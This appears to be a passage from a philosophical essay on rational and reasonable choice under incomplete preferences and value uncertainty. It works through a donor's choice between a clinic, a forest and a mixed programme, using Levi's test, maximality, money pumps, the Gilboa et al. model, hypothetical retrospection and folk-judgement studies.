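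When a ranking has gaps, which options are permitted depends on how we turn the ranking into a rule for choice. Moon contrasts an optimising norm, which permits an option only if it is at least as good as every alternative, with a maximising norm, which permits an option if it is not worse than any alternative. The optimising norm would forbid all three gifts, although the donor has to choose one, while the maximising norm permits all three.

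### Levi's test and maximality

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter test, which an option passes if it is best on at least one permissible way of evaluating the options. He calls this test V-admissibility when it applies to values in general, and E-admissibility when the evaluations are expected utilities. In *Hard Choices* (1986), Levi denies that an agent's values always yield a single ranking, and holds that a rational act must be admissible but need not be optimal.

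*Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best* (Levi, 2006) illustrates unresolved conflict with two leaders, George and Tony, who must agree on what to do in Iraq. George ranks staying the course first, a phased withdrawal second and leaving at once third, and Tony ranks them in the opposite order. If they can't settle this before they act, Levi thinks they should treat both evaluations as permissible. Whether they may compromise on a phased withdrawal then depends on whether any permissible evaluation ranks it first.

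In the legacy case, the clinic is best when *w* is at least 0.5 and the forest is best when *w* is at most 0.5. The mixed programme is not best at any value of *w*, so Levi's test excludes it. Similarly, it did not have the highest average at any credence.

Levi calls the compromises he excludes "second worst", because they are closer to the worst option than to the best on both evaluations. The legacy example shows that this isn't quite the right boundary. If we rescale each column so that the worst gift gets 0 and the best gets 1, the mixed programme gets 0.5 for welfare and 0.3 for nature. It is excluded even though it is halfway between the worst and the best for welfare. The middle of three such options is best on some weighting only if its two rescaled scores add up to at least 1. A mixed programme that scored 6 on each hypothesis would just meet this condition.

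Levi also requires that if two weights are permissible, every weight between them is permissible too. Without this convexity condition, a donor who considered only the weights 0 and 1 would have to reject a mixed programme that scored 8 on each hypothesis, since the clinic scores 10 on one and the forest 12 on the other. Yet the mixed programme would beat both by 2 points at a weight of 0.5. Levi defends the condition as open-minded, because it stops people from ruling out intermediate views prematurely. Other decision theorists who accept his test, including Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish, do not always require it.

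Maximality, the rule that Amartya Sen and Peter Walley favour, is Moon's maximising norm applied to the unanimity ranking. It excludes an option only if the same rival scores higher at every permissible weight. The mixed programme scores higher than the clinic when *w* is below 0.375, and higher than the forest when *w* is above about 0.583. Maximality therefore permits it, because neither rival beats it at every permissible weight.

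Levi thinks this lowers the standard of rational choice too far. A donor who picks the mixed programme knows that, whichever permissible weight she might settle on, she would judge some other gift better. Her brother could reply that she doesn't know which gift that would be, and that exchanging the programme for either one might make things worse by her own standards.

In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) supports maximality with a case about probabilities. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but on "black or yellow" rather than "red or yellow". The first preference fits an estimate of fewer than 30 black balls and the second an estimate of more than 30, so no single estimate supports both. Mogensen argues that maximality, unlike Levi's kind of rule, can accommodate this pair of preferences.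 People seem to like knowing the odds of the bets they choose. The mixed programme has a similar attraction, because it scores 5 whatever the weight is.

The two rules also respond differently when the available options change. Levi's test permits the mixed programme if the only other gift is the clinic, or if it is the forest, but forbids the programme when both are available. Levi accepts this consequence. (Minimax regret rejects the programme in each pair but chooses it from all three.) Under maximality, an option that is permissible against each alternative alone is also permissible when all of them are available. Adding an option can still rule out one of two permissible options and not the other. For example, a better clinic that scored 11 and 3 would exclude the original clinic but leave the forest permissible, which seems harmless.

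### Lotteries and narrower weights

If the donor may use lotteries, maximality also excludes the mixed programme, so the disagreement over it disappears. If she funds the clinic with probability *p* and the forest otherwise, her average score is 10*p* for welfare and 12 − 10*p* for nature. Both are above 5 when *p* is between 0.5 and 0.7, so any such lottery beats the mixed programme on both hypotheses, and therefore at every weighting of them. A 60% chance of the clinic, for example, averages 6 on each, the same as the 60/40 split of the money.

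This holds for any finite list of options and any range of weights that includes its end points. If an option isn't best under any weight in the range, some lottery over the other options scores higher under every weight in the range. So Levi's test and maximality can disagree only when the agent can't randomise, or when she has a reason not to judge a lottery by its average scores, such as the brother's objection to leaving either value with almost nothing.

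The donor can also narrow her weights without settling on one.

| Permissible weights on welfare | Levi's test permits | Maximality permits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Clinic, forest | All three |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Clinic, forest | Clinic, forest |
| 0.55 to 0.7 | Clinic | Clinic |

With weights from 0.55 to 0.7, the clinic scores between 6.4 and 7.6, the forest between 3.6 and 5.4, and the mixed programme 5. Since the clinic's lowest score is higher than the highest score of either alternative, both rules permit only the clinic.

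She may not be able to justify so narrow a range. Suppose her credence in welfare is exactly 0.6, but she thinks a nature point could be worth anything from half a welfare point to three. The weight on welfare then runs from 0.75 down to about 0.33, and over that range maximality permits all three gifts. More gifts are permissible because she no longer has to set aside her doubts about the common scale, as she did when averaging.

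Levi would object to treating the weights as hypotheses that might be true. If the donor had a credence of 0.6 in the weight 1 and 0.4 in the weight 0, he would say that she could average the weights and would be committed to a weight of 0.6, which would resolve the conflict she claimed to be leaving open. Savage had sketched this argument for probabilities, and Levi extends it to values. He concludes that we can suspend judgement between such evaluations but can't be uncertain which of them is true. The step from credences to an average is much more secure for probabilities than for values, where defenders of My Favourite Theory and others reject it. But the argument shows that a donor who accepts averaging, precise credences and a common scale has no use for Levi's rule.

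### Opaque sweetening

Incomplete preferences create a new difficulty when the agent is also unsure about facts. *Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) describes someone who has no preference between two items, A and B, even when one of them is slightly improved. She prefers either item with an extra dollar to the same item alone, but still doesn't prefer it to the other item.

Now a coin toss determines which of two opaque boxes contains A and which contains B. A second toss determines which box gets an extra dollar, and she sees the dollar go into the right-hand box. Must she take that box? If it contains A, she is choosing between A with a dollar and B. If it contains B, she is choosing between B with a dollar and A. She has no preference in either case, so she knows that if she could look inside, she would be content with either box. Hare uses the term "deferentialism" for the view that she may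 defer to her better-informed self, and this view permits her to take the left-hand box.

But Hare leans towards the opposite view. The dollar favours the right-hand box, and she knows of nothing that favours the left. He also compares the case with a simpler one, where a single box contains either A or B and she can take it with or without a dollar. There she clearly has to take the dollar. In both cases, one choice gives her an even chance of A or B, and the other gives her the same chance plus a dollar.

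Hare's theory, prospectism, permits an option if and only if it has the highest expected utility on at least one way of filling the gaps in the agent's preferences. However she fills them, the right-hand box is worth more than the left-hand box by the average of the value the dollar adds to A and the value it adds to B, so she must take the right-hand box.

Bales and colleagues disagree and defend a principle called Competitiveness, which permits an option if, however the facts turn out, its outcome is no worse than that of any alternative. Both options meet this condition in the case with two boxes, but in the case with one box, leaving the dollar is worse whatever the box contains. They argue that this explains our intuition about the single box better than equal chances do. If a die determines the contents, so that A is in the single box with a probability of one in six, she should obviously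 still take the dollar. If a die places A in the right-hand box with the same probability, however, prospectism permits her to take either box.

Bales and colleagues also reject the argument that only the dollar counts. In their example, a charity offers two boxes to someone who has lost everything in a fire, and tosses a coin to decide what goes in them. On heads, the left-hand box gets a voucher for a casual clothes shop, the right-hand box gets a voucher for a suit shop, and the charity adds a suit to each. On tails, the vouchers are swapped and no suit is added. The right-hand box also contains a dollar either way. The person can't rank the two vouchers, but would much rather have a suit and the casual voucher than anything that includes the suit-shop voucher. Considered separately, the suit and each voucher are as likely to be in one box as in the other, and only the right-hand box has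 the dollar. Yet the left-hand box offers a 50% chance of the outcome she wants most, and Bales and colleagues think she should take it. So an agent can't always find out what she has most reason to do by cancelling the considerations that two options share. This undermines one of Hare's arguments, but not prospectism itself, which compares whole outcomes.

In the legacy case, a donor who ranks gifts by unanimity across her utility functions has to agree with Hare, because the right-hand box has the higher expected score on every function. Competitiveness, however, would let her brother choose the mixed programme over the 60% lottery if every weight from 0 to 1 is permissible. Whether the lottery selects the clinic or the forest, the mixed programme is not worse than the selected option in the unanimity ranking. The programme is therefore competitive, even though the lottery has a higher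 average on every weight.

I think the better answer depends on why the preferences are incomplete. If one of the donor's utility functions is correct and she doesn't know which, she still knows that the correct one favours the right-hand box, so I see little reason for her to give up the dollar. If her values really contain no exchange rate, there is no correct function for her to defer to, and Competitiveness is more plausible, though still disputed. *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) argues that agents should compare lotteries by their chances of better outcomes even when they can't compare some of the outcomes. *Hard Choices Made Harder* presents an impossibility result, according to which no decision theory for such agents can satisfy a handful of constraints that are each plausible.

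### The money pump

Another objection is that an agent with incomplete preferences may accept a series of trades that is certain to leave her worse off. The donor's gifts can illustrate the trades that Bales and colleagues describe. Suppose the donor can't rank the clinic against the forest, or against a slightly improved forest with a warden's hut. She prefers the improved forest to the ordinary one and would pay $10 for the difference.

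1. She holds a contract to fund the clinic, and a broker offers to exchange it for the ordinary forest. She has no preference, so she may accept.
2. The broker offers her the improved forest for an extra $10. She prefers it even at that price, so she accepts.
3. The broker offers to exchange the improved forest for the clinic. She has no preference, so she may accept.

The donor now has the clinic again and is $10 poorer, and the broker can start over. This money pump is weaker than the one used against people with circular preferences, because they want to make every trade, while she could decline the first or the third. But a theory that permits each trade, taken separately, does not rule out the sequence.

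The common reply is that the donor's choices can take account of her earlier ones. Bales and colleagues mention two versions, in which agents either make plans and keep to them or consider what they have already given up. For instance, the donor could refuse anything worse than an option she has turned down. The third step would give her the clinic minus $10, which is worse than the clinic she gave up at the first, so she would refuse it and keep the improved forest.

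To avoid a loss, an agent sometimes has to look ahead as well as back. In an example from the discussion of *Why not subagents*, an agent prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom and can't rank anchovy against either. It has mushroom, and can trade it for anchovy and then trade the anchovy for pepperoni. If it keeps the mushroom, it misses out on pepperoni, which it prefers. The Caprice Rule, the policy under discussion, requires such an agent to make at least the first trade. The agent's preferences remain incomplete, and it can still choose either anchovy or pepperoni when no sequence of trades could lead to such a loss.

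A drawback of these replies is that they make what one may choose depend on one's past choices. Two donors with the same preferences and the same offer may be permitted different choices because one of them gave up the clinic last week. Seamus Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, uses a puzzle about scuba and safari holidays to argue that incomplete preferences are compatible with rational choice over time, and adds that preference and permission are less simply connected than the standard theory assumes. This seems right to me. Permission to choose either gift today need not include permission to switch back and forth between them at a loss.

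A case from Adam Elga, which Mogensen discusses, raises the same problem for agents with imprecise credences. One bet pays $15 if a certain claim is false and loses $10 if it is true. A second bet, offered immediately afterwards, pays $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who accepts both is certain to gain $5. But if an agent's credences in the claim range from below 0.4 to above 0.6, each bet has a negative expected value under some of those credences, so maximality permits her to decline each in turn, as does Levi's test. We can criticise her only by judging the sequence as a whole.

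Incomplete preferences also make it harder to learn what someone wants from her choices. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study a game in which an AI system has to help a person whose utility function it doesn't know. When language models are trained on preferences, people usually compare two answers and must pick one. Benavoli and colleagues prove that someone who finds the answers incomparable will look less than fully rational, because she may pick one today and the other tomorrow. In their model, an AI system always defers to a rational person, but may not defer to someone who appears less rational unless it represents its uncertainty about what she wants. They conclude that AI systems must be able to handle incomplete preferences. This supports letting people report that they can't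 rank two answers more than it supports giving the system incomplete preferences of its own.

### Does maximality permit too much?

If the permissible functions disagree widely enough, maximality permits almost anything. Mogensen illustrates this by comparing two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 to grant one wish to a critically ill child. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes bed nets, and the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the foundation saves a young child's life for about $4,500. For a donor who cares only about doing the most good, the Against Malaria Foundation looks like the clear choice.

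Mogensen argues that it isn't, once the donor considers all the consequences. Saving children may increase the population, or reduce it if parents respond by having fewer children. A larger population may damage the environment, but it may also produce more inventions. Any of these effects could slightly change the risk of human extinction, and with so many future lives at stake, even a tiny change could outweigh the direct benefit of the nets. The donor's evidence doesn't support precise probabilities for such effects. Philosophers call this cluelessness. If at least one of her permissible probability functions gives granting wishes a higher expected value than providing nets, maximality allows her to fund Make-A-Wish.

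Levi's test gives the same answer as maximality when these are the only two charities, but may be stricter when there are more. Suppose bed nets do badly on one probability function because they increase the population. A family planning programme might then do better than Make-A-Wish on that function. If at least one charity beats Make-A-Wish on each function, but no single charity does so on all of them, Levi's test excludes Make-A-Wish and maximality doesn't. Mogensen is unsure whether suitable alternatives exist, because their side effects are also hard to predict.

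He doesn't treat the result as a refutation of maximality, which he finds plausible enough that we can't rule it out. He is inclined to believe that the malaria charity is the better choice, but says he knows of no decision theory that supports this while taking long-term effects and the depth of our uncertainty seriously. Someone more confident about which charity is better could instead treat the result as a reason to reject maximality.

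Another response is to base the decision on reasons instead of total expected value. The donor may have equally compelling reasons to think that bed nets will make the distant future better and to think that they will make it worse, with no way to weigh these reasons against each other. On this view, she should give those reasons no weight and act on the ones she can weigh. A child's life matters more than a wish, so she should fund the nets.

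This fits ordinary practice, but giving the long-term reasons no weight is a substantial assumption, because she can't know that they cancel out if she doesn't know how they compare. The voucher case also suggests caution, since setting aside considerations one at a time can hide how they combine in particular outcomes.

The response is also less useful for the legacy. Mogensen's donor knows how to value outcomes and is unsure only which ones will follow. When she sets aside the distant future, she still has a large and familiar benefit to act on. The donor with the legacy knows what each gift will achieve but can't compare the clinic's benefit to welfare with the forest's benefit to nature. If she gave both reasons no weight, she would have to decide on something like the warden's hut. A small improvement would then settle the choice, although she began by denying that it could. She has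 to keep both reasons in view and use her judgement to choose one of the permissible gifts.

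## What makes a choice reasonable if no rule entails it?

When several gifts are permissible, the donor has to support her choice with arguments that fall short of proof. If she calls the choice reasonable, she should be able to say how it differs from a whim. She might say that she could defend it well to other people, that she would still approve of it later, or that she reached it carefully. These reasons can support different gifts.

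### Arguments that new considerations can defeat

No further information can weaken a valid argument, because its conclusion must be true if its premises are. In *Aristotle's Original Idea For and Against Logic in the era of AI*, Kakas (2025) traces this standard to Aristotle and calls it demonstrative necessity.

The donor's arguments are rarely like this. Suppose she reasons that human welfare is more likely than nature to be what matters, that the clinic does the most for human welfare, and that she should therefore fund the clinic. Then she remembers that she promised to protect the forest when talking to the aunt who left her the money. Both premises are still true, but they no longer give her enough reason to fund the clinic. If she later finds a letter from her aunt releasing her from the promise, they give her enough reason again. Logicians call such arguments defeasible, or non-monotonic.

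She could make the argument valid by adding a premise that no other consideration outweighs these two. The promise would then show that a premise was false, which is how a deductivist like Miller might prefer to describe the case. But she can't derive the new premise from anything she knows, because she hasn't examined every consideration that might bear on the gift. She still has to judge that she has thought of enough of them.

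The mathematician George Pólya described demonstrative reasoning as safe and final, and plausible reasoning as hazardous and provisional. Welch (2017) points out in *Coping with Ethical Uncertainty* that Pólya was defending plausible reasoning in mathematics, where one might least expect to need it. So the mere possibility of defeat is a poor reason to dismiss an argument. The donor still needs a standard for when such an argument is good enough to act on.

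### Convincing others, and being convinced

A policymaker who consults advisers may hope for an argument that would convince any reasonable person with her aims that one policy is at least as good as another. Often no such argument exists, and she has to settle for a choice that nobody can convince her is wrong. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, represent this difference with two rankings. In the objective ranking, f ≽* g means that she can convince others that option *f* is at least as good as option *g*. In the subjective ranking, f ≽^ g means that others cannot convince her that she is wrong to choose *f* over *g*.

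They compare the two rankings to two kinds of law. A criminal court convicts only if guilt is proven beyond reasonable doubt, and otherwise acquits by default. A civil court has no obvious default, so it must find for one side even when the evidence is thin. Similarly, the objective ranking may leave many pairs of options unranked, but the subjective one has to rank them all, because the policymaker will eventually do something.

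Both rankings must be transitive, so if *f* is at least as good as *g*, and *g* is at least as good as *h*, then *f* is at least as good as *h*. If one option is at least as good as another in every state, it must rank at least as high. There are also two technical conditions, which are continuity and a requirement that the agent is not indifferent between all options. The rankings differ in two respects.

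| Condition | Objective ranking | Subjective ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Ranks all options whose outcome is the same in every state | Ranks all options |
| Independence | Mixing two options with any third option does not change their order | This holds if the third option has the same outcome in every state |

An example shows why independence is weaker for the subjective ranking. One bet pays 1 in the first of two states and nothing in the second, and another bet does the reverse. An agent who knows nothing about the states may call the bets equal. But tossing a coin to choose between them gives her an even chance of winning whichever state occurs, and she may prefer that to the first bet alone. Full independence would forbid this preference. Gilboa and colleagues think she can reasonably reply that she called the bets equal only by default, and that nobody should base a theory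 on that.

Two further axioms connect the rankings:

- **Consistency:** if f ≽* g, then f ≽^ g. Her choices must respect any compelling argument.
- **Caution:** if *f* has the same outcome in every state, and *g* is not objectively at least as good as *f*, then f ≽^ g. Without a compelling argument for the uncertain option, she takes the sure thing.

Now write E(f, p) for the expected utility of *f* when the probabilities of the states are *p*. Gilboa and colleagues prove that the two rankings satisfy all these conditions if and only if there is a utility function, and a set C of probability distributions, such that:

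f ≽* g if and only if E(f, p) ≥ E(g, p) for every p in C

f ≽^ g if and only if [min over p in C of E(f, p)] ≥ [min over p in C of E(g, p)]

In the theorem, the utility function can't be constant, and the set C must be non-empty, closed and convex. The objective ranking uses unanimity, and the subjective ranking applies maximin to expected utilities. The important part is that both rankings use the same C.

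In this model, Gilboa and colleagues assume that the agent is uncertain about probabilities but has a definite utility function and knows how she would trade off her goals. They suggest that their two notions of rationality may also apply to people with incomplete tastes, but they prove no theorem for that case. Applying the model to the donor is therefore an analogy, in which value hypotheses replace states and permissible weights replace probabilities.

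The analogy also shows how the axioms produce the minimum. Suppose every weight on welfare from 0 to 1 is permissible. The clinic scores at least 2 under all of them, so it is objectively at least as good as a sure 2, an imaginary gift that scores 2 on both hypotheses. By Consistency, it is also subjectively at least as good. But it isn't objectively at least as good as a sure 2.1, because it scores only 2 if nature has all the weight. By Caution, the donor must consider the sure 2.1 at least as good as the clinic. The same is true of every sure score above 2, so by continuity the clinic is worth a sure 2. In the same way, the forest is worth a sure 0. The mixed programme is a sure 5, so she should choose it.

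| Permissible weights on welfare | Objective ranking of the clinic | Lowest scores: clinic, mixed, forest | Subjective choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Unranked against both | 2, 5, 0 | Mixed programme |
| 0.3 to 0.8 | Unranked against both | 4.4, 5, 2.4 | Mixed programme |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Above the mixed programme | 5.2, 5, 4.8 | Clinic |
| 0.5 to 1 | At least as good as both | 6, 5, 0 | Clinic |

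The analogy is weakest for Caution, which applies to options with the same outcome in every state. It is clear which options these are when there is one utility function. But the mixed programme scores 5 on both hypotheses only because of where we put the zero on each scale. If we add 100 to every nature score, its two scores differ, so it is no longer a sure thing, and the donor switches to the clinic, just as she did under maximin.

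Gilboa and colleagues regard Consistency as fundamental, but Caution as only one way to complete the ranking, and an extreme one. Suppose an option is worth 1 in every state but one, where it is worth −0.01. If the set contains every probability distribution, Caution ranks a sure 0 above this option. An agent could instead pick one distribution from the set and maximise expected utility. The donor would then fund the clinic if she gave welfare a weight of 0.6, and buy the forest if she gave it 0.4. So without Caution, each of the three gifts can be subjectively rational, but Consistency still rules out ranking the badly run clinic above the good one.

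It is less clear who has to be convinced. Two of these authors, Gilboa and Schmeidler, had earlier proposed that behaviour is irrational for someone if an analysis of it would embarrass her or make her want to change it. People are often embarrassed to learn that they chose differently when the same options were described in other words. Chess players usually aren't embarrassed to miss the best strategy, because they could not have worked it out. The authors accept that, under this definition, a person who can't follow the analysis may count as more rational than someone who can. They want the term "rational" to help advisers and decision makers talk to each other, not to reward people for being clever.

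That may suit an adviser, but it makes reasonableness depend on how easy someone is to persuade. A stubborn donor could make her choice of the badly run clinic count as reasonable by refusing to listen. It seems better to ask what flaws an informed critic could show in the choice, whether or not the donor is persuaded. The axioms help because they specify some of what the critic may point to, such as an intransitive ranking or a compelling argument that the donor has ignored.

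### Judging the choice from afterwards

After an accident, a company seldom says that the accident was an acceptable part of a policy with the highest expected utility. It usually admits that it should have done more, or blames someone else. In Hansson (2007), in *Hypothetical Retrospection*, this is a sign that expected utility reasoning is unstable, because it looks much less satisfactory once something has gone badly wrong. His alternative is for the agent to look back on the decision in imagination before she makes it:

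1. For each option, she looks for the possible developments in which it would be hardest to defend.
2. She imagines looking back from a point in each of these developments, and considers what happened along the way as well as the result.
3. She asks whether her choice was morally acceptable, using the values she holds now and only the information she had when she chose.
4. She chooses an option that is acceptable from all these viewpoints. If there isn't one, she chooses the option whose most serious failing is the least serious.

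Let d(a, v) be the degree to which option *a* violates moral requirements as seen from viewpoint *v*, with 0 for no violation. The last step then selects the option with the smallest value of

max over v of d(a, v)

Hansson distinguishes his procedure, which resembles minimax regret, from avoiding regret. An investor who turned down shares in a risky company may regret it when the price soars and still think he made the right decision given what he knew. A factory owner can defend buying a fire alarm that never went off, because there might have been a fire. From any viewpoint, the agent may appeal to what else could have happened and how likely it was.

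The donor has to adapt this procedure, because no future event will reveal that nature was what mattered. She can instead imagine becoming convinced that it was, and ask whether funding the clinic was acceptable when she gave nature a credence of 0.4. Under Hansson's restriction to present values, she should answer using the importance she gives nature now, while she is unsure, rather than the importance she would give it once convinced.

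Suppose she rates the clinic's failing at 3 if nature matters. She rates the forest's at 5 if welfare matters, because she would have left patients untreated for the sake of the less likely hypothesis. She rates the mixed programme's at 2 either way. None of the gifts is fully acceptable, so she chooses the mixed programme, whose failing is smallest. But if she can divide the money, a 60/40 split between the clinic and the forest scores 6 on each hypothesis, and she would have no good answer if asked why she had settled for the programme's 5. The programme's failing might then rise to 6, making it the hardest gift to defend.

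Once she has these ratings, the last step applies a deductive criterion, but the ratings do not follow from the scores and credences. If she used the shortfall in score as her rating, her method would reduce to minimax regret.

It is also unclear why the viewpoints should differ at all. If the donor always uses her present values and the information she had at the time of the choice, it seems that she should reach the same judgement whatever has happened since. Hansson would probably reply that imagining an outcome makes her take it seriously and notice arguments she had missed. That is a good reason to do the exercise, but it suggests that retrospection is a way to find objections, and that she needs some other standard to decide how strong they are.

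### A version for machines

*Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) turns hypothetical retrospection into an algorithm. It begins with Hansson's example of someone who can have an apple or toss a coin for a holiday in Hawaii. If she tosses the coin and loses, she can defend her choice by pointing to the good chance of a holiday, but she has no such defence for giving up that chance if she takes the apple.

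For each possible outcome of each option, the algorithm constructs an argument that choosing the option was acceptable. An argument for a rival option can attack this one. If a theory scores outcomes, the attack succeeds when the rival's outcome is better and the rival's expected score was at least as high. If a theory forbids something, the attack succeeds when only the first option's outcome broke the rule and the first option was more likely to break it. The algorithm looks for an option with no successful attacks on any of its outcomes. If it finds none, it picks the option whose unattacked outcomes have the highest total probability.

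Kolker and colleagues test the algorithm on an automated library. A student is revising the night before a test, and the system can recommend a book because its records show that every other student has borrowed it. There is a 60% chance that the student will use the book, and using it raises the chance of passing from 30% to 70%. Recommending the book therefore gives the student a 54% chance of passing, compared with 30% if the system says nothing. There is also a 5% chance that the other students will discover how the system used their data.

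If a pass is worth 1, the system recommends the book whether discovery counts as 0 or −1. If discovery counts as −5, the expected score of recommending falls to 0.54 − 0.25 = 0.29, just below the 0.30 for saying nothing, so the system says nothing. It also says nothing if a rule forbids the misuse of data, because recommending the book would always break the rule, while saying nothing is acceptable in the 30% of cases where the student passes anyway.

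In the tests with a single scale of value, the system selects the option with the higher expected score because that option can answer every attack. Each rival has at least one outcome that is worse than one of the best option's outcomes, and the rival can't answer an attack based on that difference. So on a single scale the algorithm is another way to maximise expected utility, although its explanation of the result is more conversational.

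In the legacy case, the algorithm selects the clinic if we treat the two hypotheses as possible outcomes on a common scale, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If we treat welfare and nature as separate theories, the three gifts tie because, for any two of them, each theory objects to a different one. These opposed objections cancel in the printed algorithm, whereas both count in the discussion of the data rule, but the gifts tie either way. The algorithm would still reject the badly run clinic, since both theories object to it.

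Kolker and colleagues' fallback rule also differs from Hansson's. Suppose one option is slightly objectionable however things turn out, and another is seriously objectionable in one unlikely case but beyond criticism otherwise. Hansson's rule selects the first because its worst failing is milder, while Kolker and colleagues' rule selects the second because it is probably acceptable. Neither rule follows from the idea that a choice should be defensible afterwards, so anyone automating that idea has to decide how to treat unlikely but serious failings.

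### Deliberating well

If the donor funds the clinic because its brochure was on top of the pile, she has chosen badly, even though no critic can show that she picked the wrong gift. One way to explain this is to judge her deliberation by its own qualities rather than by how likely it was to produce a good outcome. She would deliberate reasonably if she took both hypotheses seriously, looked for a better option before accepting a compromise, and listened to her brother's objections with some willingness to change her mind.

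In a related account, Gardner and Macklem (2002), in *Reasons, Reasoning, Reasonableness*, argue that an action is justified only if reasons really do support it and the agent acts for one of those reasons. The donor with the brochure fails the second condition. They also distinguish justified actions from those that are only excusable. A man who hits tourists because he mistakenly thinks, on good grounds, that they are about to attack him has a justified belief but no real reason to hit them, so his action is only excusable.

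They don't require every justified action to follow from explicit reasoning, because people can respond to reasons without deliberating about them. This seems right for someone who pulls a child out of the road. But the donor has time and knows that she is torn, so she would need an excuse for not deliberating.

Gardner and Macklem hold that a person should act for an undefeated reason, meaning one that no opposing reason outweighs or excludes from consideration. Several options may meet this standard. In their example, a woman can take her father to a screening of *Casablanca* or play tennis with her brother. She learns that the cinema has a new print of the film, but she is as torn as before. They conclude that the reasons for the two outings are incommensurable and that she may choose either. If neither value outweighs the other, the donor may likewise fund the clinic for the sake of the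 patients or buy the forest for the sake of nature.

Suppes (1981), in *The Limits of Rationality*, thinks people can learn to deliberate well without a rule to follow. He contrasts expected utility theory with an older tradition, going back to Aristotle, in which a rational person acts on good reasons. He says that consistent calculations do not guarantee good judgement. Even experimental scientists make countless decisions about what is relevant or significant, and he sees no serious evidence that an explicit theory could replace those decisions.

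Suppes compares judgement to skills such as mountain climbing or assessing horses and paintings, which people acquire through practice and coaching. He argues that teachers can train these skills even without a simple test of success. But mountaineers find out which routes fail, and buyers eventually see how a horse runs. It is much less clear how the donor would find out whether her teacher had good judgement about what ultimately matters.

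Good deliberation doesn't guarantee a reasonable choice either. She could consider everything carefully, misread one figure, and fund the badly run clinic. We might excuse her, but a critic could still show that she had made a mistake. We can judge from her deliberation whether she deserves criticism for how she chose, but we have to look at the options themselves to judge whether the choice was reasonable.

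### Choosing with very little information

Even after careful deliberation, the donor may be able to make only rough comparisons, for example that welfare is more plausible than nature. Welch proposes a method for such cases, including those in which the agent doubts whether her goals are appropriate. To compare two options, the agent identifies the state of the world in which each one does relatively well. She then asks which state is more plausible and which favourable outcome is better.

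If both comparisons favour the same option, she chooses it. If only one comparison is a tie, she chooses the option favoured by the other. If both are ties, she may choose either option. If the comparisons favour different options, the method gives no decision.

Welch's main example is Kant's case of a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding. Suppose you think the murderer probably won't believe you, whatever you say. Telling the truth saves your friend if the murderer disbelieves you, and lying saves your friend if the murderer believes you. These two outcomes are equally good, so you should choose the act that is more likely to save your friend, which is telling the truth. Kant also thought you should not lie, but for a different reason.

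Applied to the legacy, the method gives these results:

| Comparison | Favoured by plausibility | Favoured by outcome | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic or mixed programme | Clinic | Clinic (10 against 5) | Clinic |
| Forest or mixed programme | Mixed programme | Forest (12 against 5) | None |
| Clinic or forest | Clinic | Forest (12 against 10) | None |

The donor can therefore reject her brother's gift without an exact credence, but she can't choose between the clinic and the forest. The second result depends on comparing outcomes instead of gains. The clinic is 10 points better than the forest if welfare matters and 10 points worse if nature matters. The gains are equal, so she should follow the more plausible hypothesis and fund the clinic.

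Comparing only the favourable outcomes can also be dangerous. Suppose building the clinic would poison a river, so the clinic scored −1,000 on the nature hypothesis, and the forest scored 9 instead of 12. Plausibility favours the clinic, and the clinic's favourable score of 10 beats the forest's 9, so the method selects the clinic without counting the harm to the river. Welch's example avoids this problem because its outcomes are symmetrical.

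The agent can also say how confident she is in her comparisons, although this may leave more of them unresolved. High plausibility held with medium confidence ranks above low plausibility held with medium confidence, but has no definite rank against medium plausibility held with high confidence. Welch calls the resulting choices conditionally rational because they are only as good as the beliefs and values the agent supplies.

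### What people mean by "reasonable"

Ordinary people, not only theorists, seem to distinguish rational choices from reasonable ones. Grossmann, Eibach and colleagues (2020) investigated this distinction in *Folk standards of sound judgment*, using surveys, collections of texts and economic games. Participants tended to mention logic and analytical skill when describing a rational person, and more often mentioned kindness, honesty and fairness when describing a reasonable one. They also expected rational people to search for the best option and reasonable people to accept one that was good enough.

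The researchers then examined more than five billion words of online news from 2010 to 2017 and classified the 100 nouns that most often followed each adjective. In phrases about actions and decisions, "the" was 1.41 times more likely to come before "rational" than before "reasonable", while "a" was 3.84 times more likely to come before "reasonable" than before "rational". This fits the idea that people expect only one rational choice, while there may be several reasonable ones.

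In the games, participants predicted what rational and reasonable people would do, or made choices themselves. In the Dictator Game, one person decides how much of $10 to share with a stranger, who has to accept. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

| Measure | Rational | Reasonable |
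|---|---|---|
| News: nouns about individuals or abstractions | 33% | 6% |
| News: nouns that depend on context | 4% | 40% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: participants (of 387) who expected cooperation | 190 | 303 |
| Dictator Game: average offer after recalling such an action of one's own | $3.96 | $4.28 |
| Dictator Game: gave nothing after recalling such an action | 14% | 10% |

The last two rows come from an experiment with 1,116 participants. The effect on participants' own behaviour was statistically significant but small, at 32 cents out of $10, and the effect on what they expected of others was larger. The team also found the distinction in Spanish, Portuguese and Russian texts, and among bankers and street merchants in Pakistan.

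These results are about how people use the words, and can't show which standard anyone ought to follow. Also, the player's own interest conflicts with someone else's in the games, whereas the donor gains nothing from any of her gifts. A later paper, *The Reasonable, the Rational, and the Good*, is closer to her problem. It proposes that people associate rationality with well-defined problems, where they know the variables and the rules for combining them, and reasonableness with problems where they don't.

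Gardner and Macklem think that philosophers who contrast reasonableness with rationality usually rely on a caricature of the rational person, such as someone who pursues her goals ruthlessly and never questions them. On their view, a rational person already responds to every reason that bears on her choice, so the two standards are the same. If the survey participants had a similar caricature in mind, their answers would show that it is popular, not that it is accurate.

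### Does reasonableness merely approve what one already wanted?

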